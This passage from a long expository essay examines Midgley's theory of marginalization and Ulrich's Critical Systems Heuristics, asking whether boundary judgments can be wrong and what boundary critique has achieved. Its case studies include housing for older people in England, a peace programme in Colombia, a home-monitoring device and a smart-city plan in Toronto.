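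This explains why the unemployed are in the margin better than it explains why people look down on them. A society could pay benefits and leave firms free to compete without humiliating anyone. Charlton objected more broadly in 1993 that the model lacks an account of the social mechanism that produces marginalization. Midgley accepted that a sociological theory might show why local successes so rarely spread, but he did not want to commit to one theory when the leading sociologists disagree. He suggested that practitioners try several alongside his model.

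### Housing for older people

Midgley developed the model for systemic intervention, which he defines as purposeful action to create change, combined with reflection on boundaries. Practitioners explore whose boundaries and values are involved, then choose or combine methods from any tradition to suit what they find. He argues that they need both steps, because boundary critique alone may produce interesting sociology without changing anything, and practitioners who mix methods without examining boundaries may solve the wrong problem.

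*The theory and practice of boundary critique* (Midgley, Munlo and Brown, 1998) applied this to housing services for older people in England. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, had asked for research on the narrow question of how planners could add up assessments of individual older people's housing needs and use the totals in housing policy. Officials make these assessments before they provide a service.

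The team interviewed 131 people in two areas. As Midgley describes it, they began with the kinds of people they could easily identify, including older people and managers. They asked each interviewee who else to talk to, who was involved in the interviewee's work, and who was affected by it. They stopped when interviewees gave no new names.

After about twenty interviews, the team realised the brief was too narrow. Many older people said the services they received did not match what they had asked for. Managers said the agencies found it hard to work together. The team also found that assessors did not record needs the services could not afford to meet, and that legislation prevented them from changing this.

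Suppose that 50 people need a stairlift and the council can pay for 20. If assessors record only those 20 people's needs, the records will show 20 needs and 20 stairlifts. Better use of the information would then have led policy makers to believe that the service was meeting everybody's needs. In the model's terms, the other 30 people's needs were marginal because they lay outside the foundation's boundary around information but inside a wider one that included assessment and planning. The team raised the problem with the project's advisory group, which agreed to widen the brief.

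The team also had to protect older people's views. The housing and social services departments insisted that only their managers attend the discussion of the findings, because they feared bad publicity. The researchers agreed, but one acted as an advocate for everyone who was absent. Another watched for emotional conflict while the third presented the results.

They then held separate workshops for older people, for carers and voluntary organisations, and for managers and front-line staff. This let older people work out their views without professionals listening. Each group described an ideal housing service, using Ulrich's boundary questions in plain English and a planning method developed by Ackoff. The team had expected serious disagreements but found only a few, none of them large.

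Managers used the combined list to design an organisation that would bring the agencies together. The researchers offered them a standard diagram of how organisations work, with policy making at the top. The managers turned it on its side so that the clients were at the top.

So the study's brief changed, and older people helped to set the requirements for the design. The study had less effect in the other area, which dropped out after staff left. The operational researcher Richard Ormerod objected that older people should also have taken part in designing the organisation. Midgley replied that the managers' sensitivities had made a compromise necessary, and that the managers took great care over what the older people had asked for. Even if they did, the older people depended on the managers' goodwill when their wishes had to be turned into an organisation.

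The model also influenced a project in Manchester to design services for children under sixteen living on the streets. One member of the team wanted to let the children express their ideas through plays or art. Midgley feared that professionals would call the result very nice and then produce the "proper plan" themselves. The children therefore used the same planning method as the adults, and in his account they produced more detailed designs.

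### How the model differs from Ulrich's approach

People can use Ulrich's twelve questions to challenge a boundary, while Midgley's model is meant to explain why the boundary may remain in place afterwards. An unemployed woman could ask the firm's managers whose interests their plans serve, and get them to admit that they had left out the town. But if they regard her as a scrounger, they can admit this and feel no need to act. According to the model, she has to overcome their contempt as well as win the argument.

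Ulrich and Midgley also disagree about consensus. Ulrich wants a boundary to be acceptable to all the citizens concerned, but Midgley points out that even broad agreement may depend on keeping something in the margin. For example, a company, its workers and the local council might all agree to consider only human interests, which would leave nature in the margin. In his thesis, Midgley argues that people make the natural world profane when they treat it as a wilderness to conquer or a resource to use up, and he counts bullfights and circus animal acts among the rituals that express this. When everyone agrees, he wants practitioners to consider inviting outsiders who would argue for a different boundary. Ulrich's framework also allows a witness to speak for non-human nature, but someone has to notice that the witness is missing.

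Midgley also rejects Ulrich's rule that people should make only moral judgments they would apply to everyone. He thinks every moral rule has limits, and that calling it universal discourages people from looking for them. His example is British immigration law in 2000. It let people bring in only one spouse, of the opposite sex, though it was supposedly based on everyone's right not to be separated from those they love. Ulrich could reply that anyone who had tested the rule on everyone would have noticed the people it left out.

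People can explain a boundary without knowing how to change it. A woman from Israel once told Midgley that his model explained the conflict with the Palestinians, and asked what he would do about it. He replied that some problems are easier to diagnose than to solve.

### Later versions

In the late 1990s, the systems scholar Yolles adapted the model to groups whose boundaries overlap. Midgley gives the example of a health service and a social services department that both provide equipment for disabled people. Neither group's boundary contains the other's, so nobody is in a margin between them. Each group may still come to regard the other and its concerns as profane. The more powerful group can then set the agenda, withhold information or ignore the weaker group, which may respond with sabotage.

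Midgley and Pinzón (2011), in *Boundary critique and its implications for conflict prevention*, suggest using the theory before a conflict begins. People can discuss their values while they are still willing to listen, and agree on fair procedures for making decisions when they can't reach consensus. The paper also introduces a model of how people come to interpret the same concern differently. Mediators, for whom it was first developed, can use it to help people understand one another or to describe the concern in a way that makes conflict less likely.

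Early critical work on power in systems thinking was mainly about class. Smith and Midgley list many later studies, some as recent as 2025, that examine other social identities. *Marginalization and Identity*, Vachkova's (2021) thesis on the Bulgarian ban, is one.

In 2016, after a campaign led by a right-wing party, Bulgaria banned people from covering the mouth, ears and forehead. Before the pandemic, the only people who regularly covered these parts of the face were a small minority of Muslim women. The law does not mention religion, but *The rules we live by* reports that the official reasons attached to an earlier bill referred to "alien Islamic forms". In Midgley's terms, those reasons gave the veil a profane status, and the law then enforced that status in neutral language.

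The paper draws on 35 discussions with Muslims in Bulgaria in 2018, which revealed four contrasting views of the ban. Two statuses are too few to describe four views, so the paper uses Douglas's later work to extend the theory from pairs of opposites to a spectrum. Douglas compared societies by how strongly they enforce shared classifications and how closely they tie individuals to groups. The paper also focuses more on the state, which can use the law to strengthen one group's moral views and weaken another's.

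### What would count against the model?

A boundary dispute would count against the model if it lasted for decades while both sides spoke of the people in the margin without contempt or reverence. So would institutions that kept protecting a group that nearly everyone despised. People accused of terrible crimes might be an example, since many countries pay for their lawyers although the public has little sympathy for them. If employment offices replaced weekly signing with a yearly letter, and neither attitudes nor policy changed, it would be hard to argue that the ritual had been sustaining them.

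However, Midgley's account makes it difficult for any of these observations to count against the model. In his thesis, he says that people may act out the sacred and profane statuses unconsciously, so they need not express any contempt. Both statuses can exist at once, so a defender of the model could say that accused people are profane to the public and sacred to the law. "Ritual" could cover almost any office routine. The model also does not predict which status will prevail, because Midgley thinks this depends on the system's history and its relations with other systems.

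Nursing students who learned the model in a workshop applied it to divisions between hospital disciplines, relations between men and women, and the treatment of people with dementia. Midgley was surprised by how much they could do with it. The model is a good tool for reflection because it fits such different cases so easily, but for the same reason it may not rule much out as an explanation.

The housing study illustrates the model more than it tests it. The team expected professionals to devalue older people's views and planned the work accordingly. They found that a minority of professionals resisted hearing them. But older people and professionals wanted much the same service, and unmet needs went unrecorded because of legislation and a shortage of money. This suggests that a margin can persist without much of a clash between ethics. Midgley could answer that people who agree about an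 ideal service may still disagree about who should go without when money is short.

Another limit of Midgley's model is that it explains how a boundary survives a dispute, but some boundaries survive because the people outside them do not know there is anything to dispute. DuPont's neighbours did not know about the PFOA, so there was no open conflict, and there is no sign that the managers who left them out despised them.

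The Bulgarian research comes closest to testing the model, because it makes a claim about what changed after the ban. *The rules we live by* concludes that the four views, and the pattern of marginalization connecting them, did not exist in that form before the ban. If so, the model's usual order was partly reversed, since Midgley describes a conflict that institutions later stabilize, and here an institution helped create the pattern. The evidence is limited because it relies on what people remembered two years after the ban, with no earlier interviews for comparison.

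A stronger test would follow several towns that were about to decide on the same boundary, such as whether to house people from outside the area. Researchers would record how residents and officials spoke about those people before the decision, and use this to predict which towns would keep the narrower boundary. If contempt predicted the decisions no better than the state of each town's budget did, the model would have failed.

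## If systems are ways of looking, can a boundary be wrong?

Following several towns over time might show why some keep a narrow boundary, but not whether that boundary is wrong. If a system is only a way of looking at a situation, it may seem that nothing could show whether a boundary is wrong. The boundary need not match any division that exists in the world, and critics who call it wrong may simply prefer to look at something else.

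Suppose a farmer keeps sheep in a fenced field on top of a hill. Her own pond lies to the west, and to the east is a spring where three households get their drinking water. She says her sheep do no harm outside the farm, by which she means the field and the pond. Churchman, Checkland, Ulrich and Midgley would disagree about what kind of mistake, if any, she could be making.

### Systems in the world or in the inquiry

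Churchman is the hardest of the four to place. Ulrich and Reynolds say he preferred to think of systems as real things, and his 1962 paper does begin, "Man lives in a world of many systems." Midgley credits him with almost the opposite view, that boundaries are personal or social constructs that limit what counts as relevant knowledge. The two readings are compatible if Churchman thought connections in the world are real but people decide where to stop following them. In that case, the farmer's boundary is wrong if following the connections further would reverse her conclusion, as counting the council's costs did for the hospital. She could never be certain it was right, because there would always be more connections to follow.

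In soft systems thinking, as Checkland defines it, the word "system" applies to the process of inquiry, not to the world. A system is an epistemological device, a tool for finding things out. "A system to produce wool" and "a system to keep the hill in the family" are two such tools. Neither describes the hill, so neither can describe it falsely. A model can still be a poor tool, for example if the activities in the wool model would not produce any wool.

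Three leaders of an agricultural programme at Hawkesbury in Australia recall in *Soft systems thinking, soft systems practice* that they could not see how to combine learning from experience with a syllabus about farm ecosystems until Checkland's view of inquiry as a learning system gave them a way. But this view does not help to assess the farmer's claim, which is about the spring rather than a way of looking at it. Someone comparing a model with the farm might ask whether anybody checks the spring, but would have to go there to find out whether it was clean.

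### Comparing maps with maps

Ulrich's objection to checking a model against the situation draws on a remark by the Polish-American writer Alfred Korzybski, that a map is not the territory. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that anyone's perception of the situation is already a map, as a systems model is. When the farmer looks at the hill, she notices the grass, the sheep and the state of the fence, because she looks after them. The households notice a spring below a field full of animals. "Situation" and "system" therefore differ only in degree. A "situation" is a rough description close to everyday perception, and a "system" is a more deliberate and abstract one.

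A good geographical map includes a scale and a key to its symbols, and Ulrich and Reynolds want people to state the assumptions behind other maps too. Since nobody can check a map against the territory itself, they suggest comparing maps and asking which judgments explain the differences. They deny that anyone has the single right map, but they still see a point in discussion, because people need to understand how their maps differ and what the differences mean for everyone concerned.

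Comparing maps would show that the farmer had left out the spring, but not whether water from her field reaches it. To find out, someone could pour harmless green dye on the grass on a wet day and watch the spring. Ulrich could fairly say that the result would be another map, since somebody chose where to pour the dye and how long to watch. But if the farmer's map implies that the spring will stay clear, and the spring turns green, her map has failed. She can recognise this without a view of the hill that is free of maps.

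Korzybski's remark allows for such failures. Mingers (2014), in *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy*, quotes the full sentence, which adds that a map is useful because, "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory".

### Who draws the boundary?

Midgley thinks it is a mistake to start by separating the observer from the world. Earlier systems thinkers had tried to avoid this split by specifying what kind of thing produces knowledge. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who popularized general systems theory, chose a living organism that takes in and gives out material. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson chose a circuit of information running through an organism and its surroundings. The biologist Humberto Maturana chose an organism that continually produces itself and uses language. In Midgley's view, each theory leaves out something that matters to the others.

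He starts instead with the act of drawing a boundary, because it defines the observer as well as what the observer sees. He calls this a process philosophy. When the farmer decides that the farm includes only the field and the pond, she makes a first-order judgment, which is about the world outside her. A second-order judgment is about whoever or whatever produced the first one. That might be the farmer alone, the farmer together with a property plan that shows ownership but not drainage, or the whole sheep trade and its habits. Depending on the answer, the remedy might be to talk to the farmer, give her a better map, or change how colleges train farmers.

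Someone could then ask who made the second-order judgment, and so on forever. Midgley replies that people make these judgments one after another and soon have to turn to other matters.

He gives boundary judgments priority only in that analysts should look at them first, and does not say they are more real than hills or sheep. He thinks people can restate most theories, including theories about the material world, as sets of boundary judgments. Marx, for example, drew his boundary around the economy and society and left out the ecosystems they depend on. Restating Marx's theory this way keeps its main ideas but makes it harder to believe that his boundary is the only correct one.

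Mingers objects that this avoids the main question of whether boundaries are purely the observer's constructs, independent of any external world. If they are, it is unclear what a systemic intervention is supposed to change. If they are not, Midgley needs to explain how the boundaries people draw relate to any that already exist.

One of Midgley's examples suggests that he cannot treat boundaries as independent of the world. He writes that Britain's compulsory seat-belt law did not reduce deaths and injuries as expected, because drivers felt safer and took greater risks. He blames analysts for leaving this reaction out. Accident records would show whether he is right about the drivers. If he is, the analysts based their boundary on a false belief about how people would behave.

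### Boundaries that exist whether or not anyone looks

Mingers is a critical realist. Critical realism is a philosophy that Roy Bhaskar developed in Britain from the 1970s. It holds that the world exists independently of what people know about it, but that their knowledge is fallible and depends on their point of view. It has much in common with systems thinking. Mingers notes in *The Contribution of Systemic Thought to Critical Realism* that its central ideas include emergence and open systems.

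Mingers agrees with Checkland that people have no direct access to the world and can never prove that a system exists. But it does not follow that systems do not exist. Bhaskar called this mistaken inference the "epistemic fallacy", which means treating a question about what exists as a question about what people can know.

Critical realists instead ask whether something has effects. If people have to assume a boundary to explain what they observe, they may provisionally accept that it exists. A cell, for example, produces and maintains a membrane that lets some substances through and keeps others out, and cells did this long before anyone studied them. The ridge between two valleys likewise determines which way the rain runs, whether or not anyone has mapped it.

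Some boundaries have no physical barrier. In a gas heater with a pilot light, the flame warms a sensor, the sensor keeps the gas valve open, and the gas feeds the flame. Mingers argues that the way such a loop works separates it from its surroundings. If the flame goes out, the loop cannot restart itself, however anyone describes it.

He does not claim that every object has one correct boundary. Skin is a boundary for light but not for X-rays, and a fence keeps in sheep but not insects or birds. Anyone who names a boundary therefore needs to say what it is a boundary for. On the farmer's hill, the fence is a boundary for sheep and the ridge is one for rain running over the ground. A layer of clay might send underground water in another direction. The farmer can choose which of these boundaries to ask about, but the location of the ridge does not depend on her choice.

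Checkland replied to Mingers privately that hard systems thinking is an occasional special case of soft systems thinking, and that it is sometimes fruitful and harmless to choose to see part of the world as a system. Mingers answered that this still makes it a matter of choice. The example partly supports both of them. The farmer can decide whether to ask about rain, but her choice of worldview doesn't affect the answer.

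The realist argument is harder to apply to society. Mingers looked for social systems that produce their own boundaries, as cells do, but could not show that they generally exist. Someone may feel Mancunian, English, British or European depending on who they are with, and trade and communications cross the borders of all these places.

Even so, he argues that some social descriptions are more accurate than others. He borrows Bhaskar's example of the Nazi genocide. It is true that the victims died and that the Nazis killed them, but it is more accurate to say that the Nazis murdered them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks differences in worldview put social descriptions beyond criticism, though it would not help a council decide who belongs to "the community".

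### A third boundary for CSH

In *Introducing Critical Systems Heuristics 2.0*, Goede and Goede (2025) use critical realism to extend Ulrich's framework. They wanted to understand why employees work around badly designed information systems. Employees do this to get their jobs done properly, but it makes it harder for the organisation to enforce its rules.

Goede and Goede find two boundaries in CSH, one between resources and environment and one between the involved and the affected. They add a third, which prompts people to consider what causal structures and feedback loops might be producing unintended consequences.

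Suppose a hospital's record system logs nurses out after two minutes to protect patients' privacy. On a busy ward, the nurses leave one person's account open for everyone, so the records no longer show who changed what. Managers respond by cutting the limit to one minute, and the nurses share accounts even more. Ulrich's original questions could show that the managers control the limit and that patients may suffer from errors nobody can trace. The third boundary would also prompt the managers to ask whether their response was making the problem worse.

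A careful analyst might discover this anyway, since Ulrich defines a plan's purpose by its actual consequences. But his questions are mostly about who and what, so it helps to add one about causes. The suspected loop is a hypothesis until someone tests it, for example by allowing ten minutes on some wards and counting the shared accounts. Even a clear result would not show how much privacy patients should give up for faster care. Goede and Goede keep Ulrich's aim of giving the people affected a voice, which a causal diagram cannot do by itself.

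### Four faults

A boundary can be wrong even if systems are only ways of looking. It can have at least four faults, which people can recognise without first agreeing on whether systems exist. The farmer could draw a boundary with any one of these faults and none of the others.

Her boundary might rest on a false belief about what crosses it. Suppose the ridge runs 40 metres inside her eastern fence, and rain falling on the strip between them washes sheep droppings down to the spring. She has considered the spring, but she thinks the ridge runs along the fence, so she tells the households that no rain from her field reaches the spring.

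She might also fail to disclose her boundary. Suppose she tells the households that a laboratory tested the water and found it clean. The result is correct, but the sample came from her pond, and the households assume she means their spring.

The boundary can also be too narrow for the conclusion she draws from it. This time she tests the spring and shows everyone the report, which covers one July sample tested for bacteria. She concludes that the water is safe all year. She has hidden nothing, but a sample from a dry month is weak evidence about the water in January, and a test for bacteria cannot detect the chemicals she uses against parasites.

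Finally, the people who bear the consequences may have had no say. Suppose she tests the spring every week for a year, checks for every likely contaminant, and publishes the results. She correctly concludes that the water will be unsafe for about ten days each winter, and decides that the households can boil it on those days. Her facts are right, she has disclosed them, and her conclusion goes no further than they do. But she alone decided that the inconvenience is acceptable, and it is the households who have to put up with it.

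This last fault is in the boundary as well as in how she made the decision, because a boundary judgment also covers whose views count, and she left out the households' views. The same arrangement could have been fine if they had agreed to it, perhaps in return for a filter.

### What evidence can settle

Evidence can settle whether a belief about what crosses a boundary is false. It can also help establish the other three faults, but it cannot settle everything people need to decide about them.

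| Fault | What evidence and reasoning can show | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about what crosses | Whether rain from the field reaches the spring | How sure they need to be before moving the sheep |
| Undisclosed boundary | Whether the farmer said where the sample came from | How much she has to disclose, and to whom |
| Boundary narrower than the conclusion | Whether one July sample supports a claim about the whole year | Whether to limit the claim or pay for more tests |
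| No say for those who bear the consequences | Who drinks from the spring, and whether anyone asked them | Whether they may refuse, and who decides if they and the farmer disagree |

Confusing these faults can lead people to the wrong remedy. DuPont's employees had already found PFOA in the tap water around the plant, so more sampling would not have corrected the boundary the executives used in 1984. The neighbours needed to know the result and have a say in what happened next. The consensus that low exposure was harmless was a separate mistake, which medical research could correct.

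Two boundaries can also differ without either being wrong. The farmer can use the fence to count her sheep while a water inspector uses the ridge to protect the spring. These boundaries conflict only when someone has to decide whether sheep may graze on the eastern strip. Measurements can show what grazing there would do to the water, but not whether the farmer's income matters more than the households' convenience.

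That choice must be made legitimately, and Ulrich leaves it to democratic institutions. A vote alone may not be enough. If the whole village voted on the eastern strip and most voters earned their living from wool, the three households could lose without anyone having considered their case.

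## What has happened when boundary critique was used?

Asking boundary questions can change what people discuss without changing what they decide. In the study of housing for older people, the questions changed the discussion and also led to a decision, as the advisory group agreed to widen the researchers' brief. It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers have published few uses of boundary critique and most reports come from the people who ran the projects.

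### Seventy-seven papers

Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023) knew of no systematic review of research on CSH before their own, *Critical Systems Heuristics: a Systematic Review*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "Critical Systems Heuristics" and found 111 documents. After removing duplicates and conference papers and keeping only peer-reviewed articles and reviews, they had 77. Similar unfiltered searches returned 1,250 documents for soft systems methodology, about eleven times the 111 for CSH, and 2,289 for cognitive mapping, in which people draw how they think the parts of a problem are connected.

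They suggest that the complexity of Ulrich's ideas may have put people off, along with the long dispute over whether CSH suits all social problems, as Ulrich thinks, or only those where some people can coerce others.

The figures count only publications, and a council that works through the twelve questions has no reason to write a paper about it. The search also misses work that uses boundary critique under another name. Neither the housing study nor Reynolds's work in Botswana is among the 77. Leaving out conference papers probably removed some work on software, because computer scientists often publish at conferences.

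Eleven of the 77 papers are theoretical. Education is the largest field of application, with seven papers, or ten counting those on university quality assurance and school or university timetables. Agriculture has five, and health, public services and technology have four each. Hutcheson and colleagues think CSH suits education because students seldom have a say in how they are taught. Another reason may be that lecturers can often change their own courses, so they can act on what they learn without persuading a ministry.

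Only 12 of the 77 papers report using an action research design. Goede co-authored five of them, so much of the evidence on CSH in action comes from a small group of researchers. Some of the other papers analyse events that were already over, which may help later projects but came too late for the people involved. Johnstone and Tate, for example, used CSH to examine how the managers of an emergency services IT project had marginalized frontline workers.

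Hutcheson and colleagues set out to clarify the concepts of CSH rather than measure its effects, and they do not count how many of the projects led to a different decision.

### Peace education in Colombia

Hutcheson and colleagues call a project in Colombian schools perhaps the most impactful use of CSH. Over several years, Luis Pinzón-Salcedo and María Alejandra Torres-Cuello used CSH and other methods to develop a programme against violence with the people whom the violence affected most. They reported on the project in 2018.

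According to Hutcheson and colleagues' summary of the report, CSH led participants to ask what lay behind their moral judgments. They went from asking which measures would bring an improvement to asking why they considered it an improvement. The project also changed who made the decisions by giving people from a marginalized community a part in designing the programme.

Pinzón-Salcedo and Torres-Cuello report that the programme has affected more than a million people, some of them outside the schools. If so, it is by far the largest result reported for CSH. But that figure measures the programme's reach, not whether it reduced violence. It is also unclear how much CSH contributed, since the researchers used it alongside other methods, and a popular programme with committed teachers might have spread just as far without it.

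*Systems thinking concepts within a collaborative programme evaluation methodology* (2022) describes the same two researchers' later evaluation of a peace-building programme called Hermes, which may be the programme in their 2018 report or a similar one. The Bogotá Chamber of Commerce runs Hermes, which trains pupils to mediate conflicts at school. *Programa de Convivencia Estudiantil para la Competitividad "Hermes"* (2025), by APC-Colombia, the government's agency for international cooperation, lists the programme's targets for 2024: 10,900 certificates for pupils and teachers, 34,500 people attending activities, and 500 schools taking part. The agency presents attendance as a measure of effectiveness. Reynolds had criticised one of the Botswana projects for relying on participation in much the same way.

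In 2023 the industrial engineering department of the Universidad de los Andes, where Pinzón-Salcedo teaches, evaluated Hermes and concluded that it had a sound gender perspective. That finding concerns how the programme works, not how pupils treat each other. To learn whether Hermes reduces violence, someone would have to count fights or injuries before and after schools join, and compare the counts with those at similar schools that have not joined.

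### Microphones in the home

HomeSound is a Spanish project to help frail elderly people who live at home. Its developers want to use microphones and software to pick out unusual sounds, which might mean someone has had an accident or changed their routine. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* describes how a team used CSH early on to work out what the device should do. The requirements engineer, based in Spain, had never used CSH. Two researchers in Toronto who knew it well acted as mentors.

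The team drew up six ideal maps in turn. After each one, they looked for weaknesses and decided what to consult next.

| Map | New source | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer's memory of earlier conversations | The aim is to make elderly people more independent. Success means more years living alone at home, and fewer distress calls would be an assurance of it |
| 2 | Notes of those conversations | Families become beneficiaries, and so do society and the health-care system |
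| 3 | A social worker and a psychologist | The device offers security, not independence. Fewer distress calls no longer count as an assurance of success |
| 4 | A philosopher who studies technology and privacy | Autonomy becomes a main aim, because elderly people should be able to decide when to get help |
| 5 | An IT security specialist | Sound monitoring may be the wrong solution, because microphones in a home carry risks of their own. Regular security audits become an assurance of success |
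| 6 | A standard template for requirements documents | Serving society and saving social security money become "unrealistic aims" |

The team learned, for example, that a drop in distress calls is not always a good sign, because someone with early dementia might call less when they no longer notice that anything is wrong. The team also realised that a device meant to give people more control over their lives could reduce it, for instance by alerting a daughter to a fall that her father would rather have kept to himself.

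Boundary critique can lead people to narrow a boundary, as the team did in their last map. Map 2 had included the aims of society and the health-care system, but when the team had to write down exactly what the device would do for each, they found that it could meet only small parts of those aims.

The maps are good evidence that the discussion changed, because the team recorded its aims before and after each step and can say what prompted each revision. There is much less evidence that decisions changed. The team produced a requirements document, but does not report that the developers changed the device or reconsidered the microphones after the security specialist's warning. The team had begun to collect elderly people's own views, but none of the six maps included them. The maps relied on professionals and notes of conversations to represent the people who would live with the microphones.

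An engineer who interviewed the same four specialists without the twelve questions might have learned most of this. It counts in favour of CSH that the questions helped the team see whom to interview. They went to the social worker and the psychologist because they doubted the measures of success, and to the security specialist after noticing that they had neglected security. But the engineer also had two mentors criticising every draft, which would improve most people's work whatever method they used.

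The team compared its results with sample requirements documents, including one that comes with the template. The samples dealt mainly with a system's features and less with the values of the people concerned. The team acknowledges that comparing a real project with a teaching example is unfair. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* nevertheless calls CSH "invaluable". Becker, one of the paper's co-authors, writes in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design* that CSH "proved to be very powerful", so both judgments come from people who took part.

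### A smart city in Toronto

Curtis McCord and Christoph Becker, two members of the HomeSound team, also used CSH on a project they did not run. Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, planned to develop 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront with the public agency Waterfront Toronto. Sensors would monitor the neighbourhood, and Sidewalk Labs expected it to become the most measurable community in the world. For *Sidewalk and Toronto*, McCord and Becker read the official documents and press coverage and attended several planning sessions. They set out the developers' answers to the twelve questions, then compared them with what critics were saying.

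The plan promised homes for people of all income levels, and the developers raised the share of affordable homes to 40 per cent. But they used the city's definition, under which a home is affordable if it costs less than the market rate. Housing advocates usually call a home affordable if it costs less than 30 per cent of a household's income. If the market rent for a flat were $2,500 a month, a flat at $2,400 would be affordable by the city's definition, but by the advocates' definition it would be affordable only to a household earning more than $96,000 a year. More than a third of Toronto's residents could not afford market rents, and the developers intended half of the affordable homes for people on middle incomes. The definition had changed who would benefit, although the official list of beneficiaries stayed the same.

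McCord and Becker found a similar problem with the data from the sensors. The developers proposed an independent trust to look after it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner for Ontario, resigned from the project's expert panel because the plan did not require companies to anonymise data when they collected it. McCord and Becker argue that a deeper question was who would own and control the system. Hundreds of people attended public meetings, but the organisers asked them about values and parts of the plan, and gave them little chance to discuss who should govern it.

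This analysis usefully shows how a consultation can be busy and still avoid the main issue, but there is no sign that it changed any decision. The developers had raised the share of affordable homes after a report by young people on the project's own fellowship programme and criticism from ACORN, a community organisation. In May 2020, Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project and blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. Its critics had been campaigning for more than two years by then and may have made the plan slower and less profitable. Nobody can tell from the outcome how much they influenced it, let alone what CSH added.

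McCord and Becker also relied heavily on critics who already had a public platform, such as Cavoukian and a former head of the company that makes the BlackBerry. They admit that a wider range of people should have helped draw up the map.

### Self-driving cars

Five years after the HomeSound study appeared in a journal, software researchers were still proposing uses for CSH more often than testing them. In *Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering*, Muhammad, Inayat and Knauss (2025) propose that engineers use it with a set of ethical guidelines when deciding what a self-driving car should do. The guidelines would help engineers deal with ethical problems, and CSH would help them notice their assumptions about whom the car affects. For instance, an engineer might realise that they had been thinking of the passenger as the customer and of cyclists only as obstacles.

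Muhammad and colleagues describe this as a vision, so there is no change in a discussion or decision to report yet. They also say a lack of empirical studies is holding back responsible software design.

### Compared with what?

Hutcheson and colleagues describe no study in which similar groups worked on the same problem, some with CSH and some with another method. The nearest cases are projects that used more than one method. Setianto and colleagues combined CSH, SSM and diagrams of cause and effect to study small beef farms in Indonesia. Hart and Paucar-Caceres used CSH to review an earlier SSM study of mining in Peru. They saw a risk that the data-driven research that government and industry wanted next would push local communities aside. This shows that CSH can add something to SSM, but not that CSH would have done better from the start, since a second look at a project often reveals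 something new.

Some researchers prefer CSH to SSM. Venter and Goede, who worked on business intelligence systems, concluded that SSM's early focus on action may lead to poor solutions where power is unequal. Hutcheson and colleagues go further, saying that CSH has more potential than soft methods to give insight into coercion because its questions are directly about control and legitimacy. It is reasonable to expect people to learn more about power if they ask about it, but this argument rests on the wording of the questions, and a frightened employee may answer a direct question about power less honestly than an indirect one.

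The published cases do show that people can learn to use the questions on a real project, and that the questions sometimes reveal omissions they had missed. A few also show a link to decisions. Besides the housing study, Luckett's work on South African universities influenced the final design of a policy. The cases don't give a success rate, because failures are probably missing from the 77. A team whose boundary questions produced nothing useful has less to write about, and journals may be less willing to publish its work.

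A controlled comparison would be difficult for something like the Colombian programme, because no two communities are alike, but much easier for a project like HomeSound. Researchers could give 20 engineers the same brief, number of interviews and hours with a mentor, so that extra interviews and mentoring would no longer favour CSH. Half the engineers would use the twelve questions, and the other half would use an ordinary checklist of stakeholders. Elderly people who did not know which method each engineer had used could then judge which requirements documents had missed something important to them. To study the effect on decisions, the researchers would also have to return a year later and see which of those concerns had affected what the developers built.

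## What can boundary critique not do?

Such a trial would test the twelve questions among people who are free to answer them, but critics have long doubted whether the questions are useful against someone who can refuse to discuss them.

### When nobody has to answer

In 1997, Midgley defined coercion as the "closure of debate". According to Hutcheson and colleagues, he argued from this definition that nobody can use CSH in coercive situations, because it needs reflective debate between the parties and these situations have none. Midgley concluded that systems practitioners who want to free people from coercion must also take up campaigning and political action.

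In 2003, Ulrich defined coercion as "structural conditions that create an asymmetry of discursive chances". By this definition, coercion exists wherever some people have a better chance than others of making their case. He regards this as the normal state of real discussions.

A dispute that Flood and Jackson describe shows the difference between the two definitions of coercion. Police in the London borough of Lambeth wanted to stop people carrying knives. Since 1984, the law had required as much suspicion for a search as for an arrest. The chief superintendent at Kennington issued a statement that in effect let officers confiscate weapons without arresting or charging anyone. Suppose an officer searches a teenager on the street. The teenager cannot argue about what counts as reasonable suspicion, so the search is coercive by either definition. A week later, the same teenager debates the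 police at a public meeting, but the officers know the law better, and the teenager may be afraid of being searched again. The meeting is coercive only by Ulrich's definition.

Each conclusion depends largely on how coercion is defined. If coercion means that there is no debate, a method that needs debate must fail. If it means that people have unequal chances in a debate, CSH can help, because Ulrich designed it for unequal debates. But under that definition almost every meeting is coercive, and the term covers a shy student as well as a prisoner. Hutcheson and colleagues accept this and suggest treating coercion as a matter of degree. That works for most meetings, but not for the teenager on the street, for whom boundary questions are useless.

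However, people who cannot argue at one time may be able to argue later. Midgley worked on a British project about mental health and criminal justice with people the authorities had recently detained against their will. He expected them to reject forced detention altogether, but none of them did. They wanted to discuss in detail when it was legitimate, for example when someone else was in danger. They could hardly have discussed the rules for detention while somebody was detaining them.

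Ulrich also concedes much of Midgley's practical point in an exchange with a reader. He accepts that some powerful people listen only when ignoring others would harm their own interests. In such cases he considers pressure and public shaming the second-best option, as long as they have democratic backing. He puts argument first partly because people who apply pressure need to show that they are entitled to.

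Midgley is therefore right that boundary questions achieve nothing by themselves when nobody has to answer them. The questions can still help campaigners decide what to demand and notice whom their demands leave out.

### A test in South Africa

Kathy Luckett, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, used CSH in a setting between these extremes. After apartheid, the South African government wanted to transform universities that had very unequal standards and high drop-out rates, especially among black students. A 1997 law provided for a Higher Education Quality Committee, which began work in 2001 with the power to audit universities and accredit their courses.

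In *The Introduction of External Quality Assurance in South African Higher Education*, Luckett (2007) sent all 21 universities questionnaires about the committee's plans. Sixty per cent responded about audits and 71 per cent about accreditation. She then interviewed managers, academics and the committee's own officials. Their opinions of the plans depended more on the race and class position that apartheid had given them than on their jobs.

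The committee changed its plans. *The quality assurance of teaching and learning in higher education* (2006), a thesis on the same process, found that consultation helped improve the final policies greatly, but serious differences remained between the committee and some groups. According to Hutcheson and colleagues, Luckett doubted that CSH had done much about power, because the new democratic state had a dominant influence on policy.

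This was not a coercive situation by Midgley's definition, so the improvements do not count against his argument. It was coercive by Ulrich's definition, and CSH still did some good. The committee's position matters more here than either definition. The committee needed universities to accept its authority, because otherwise they might not have carried out its policies, so it had a reason to listen to them about the details.

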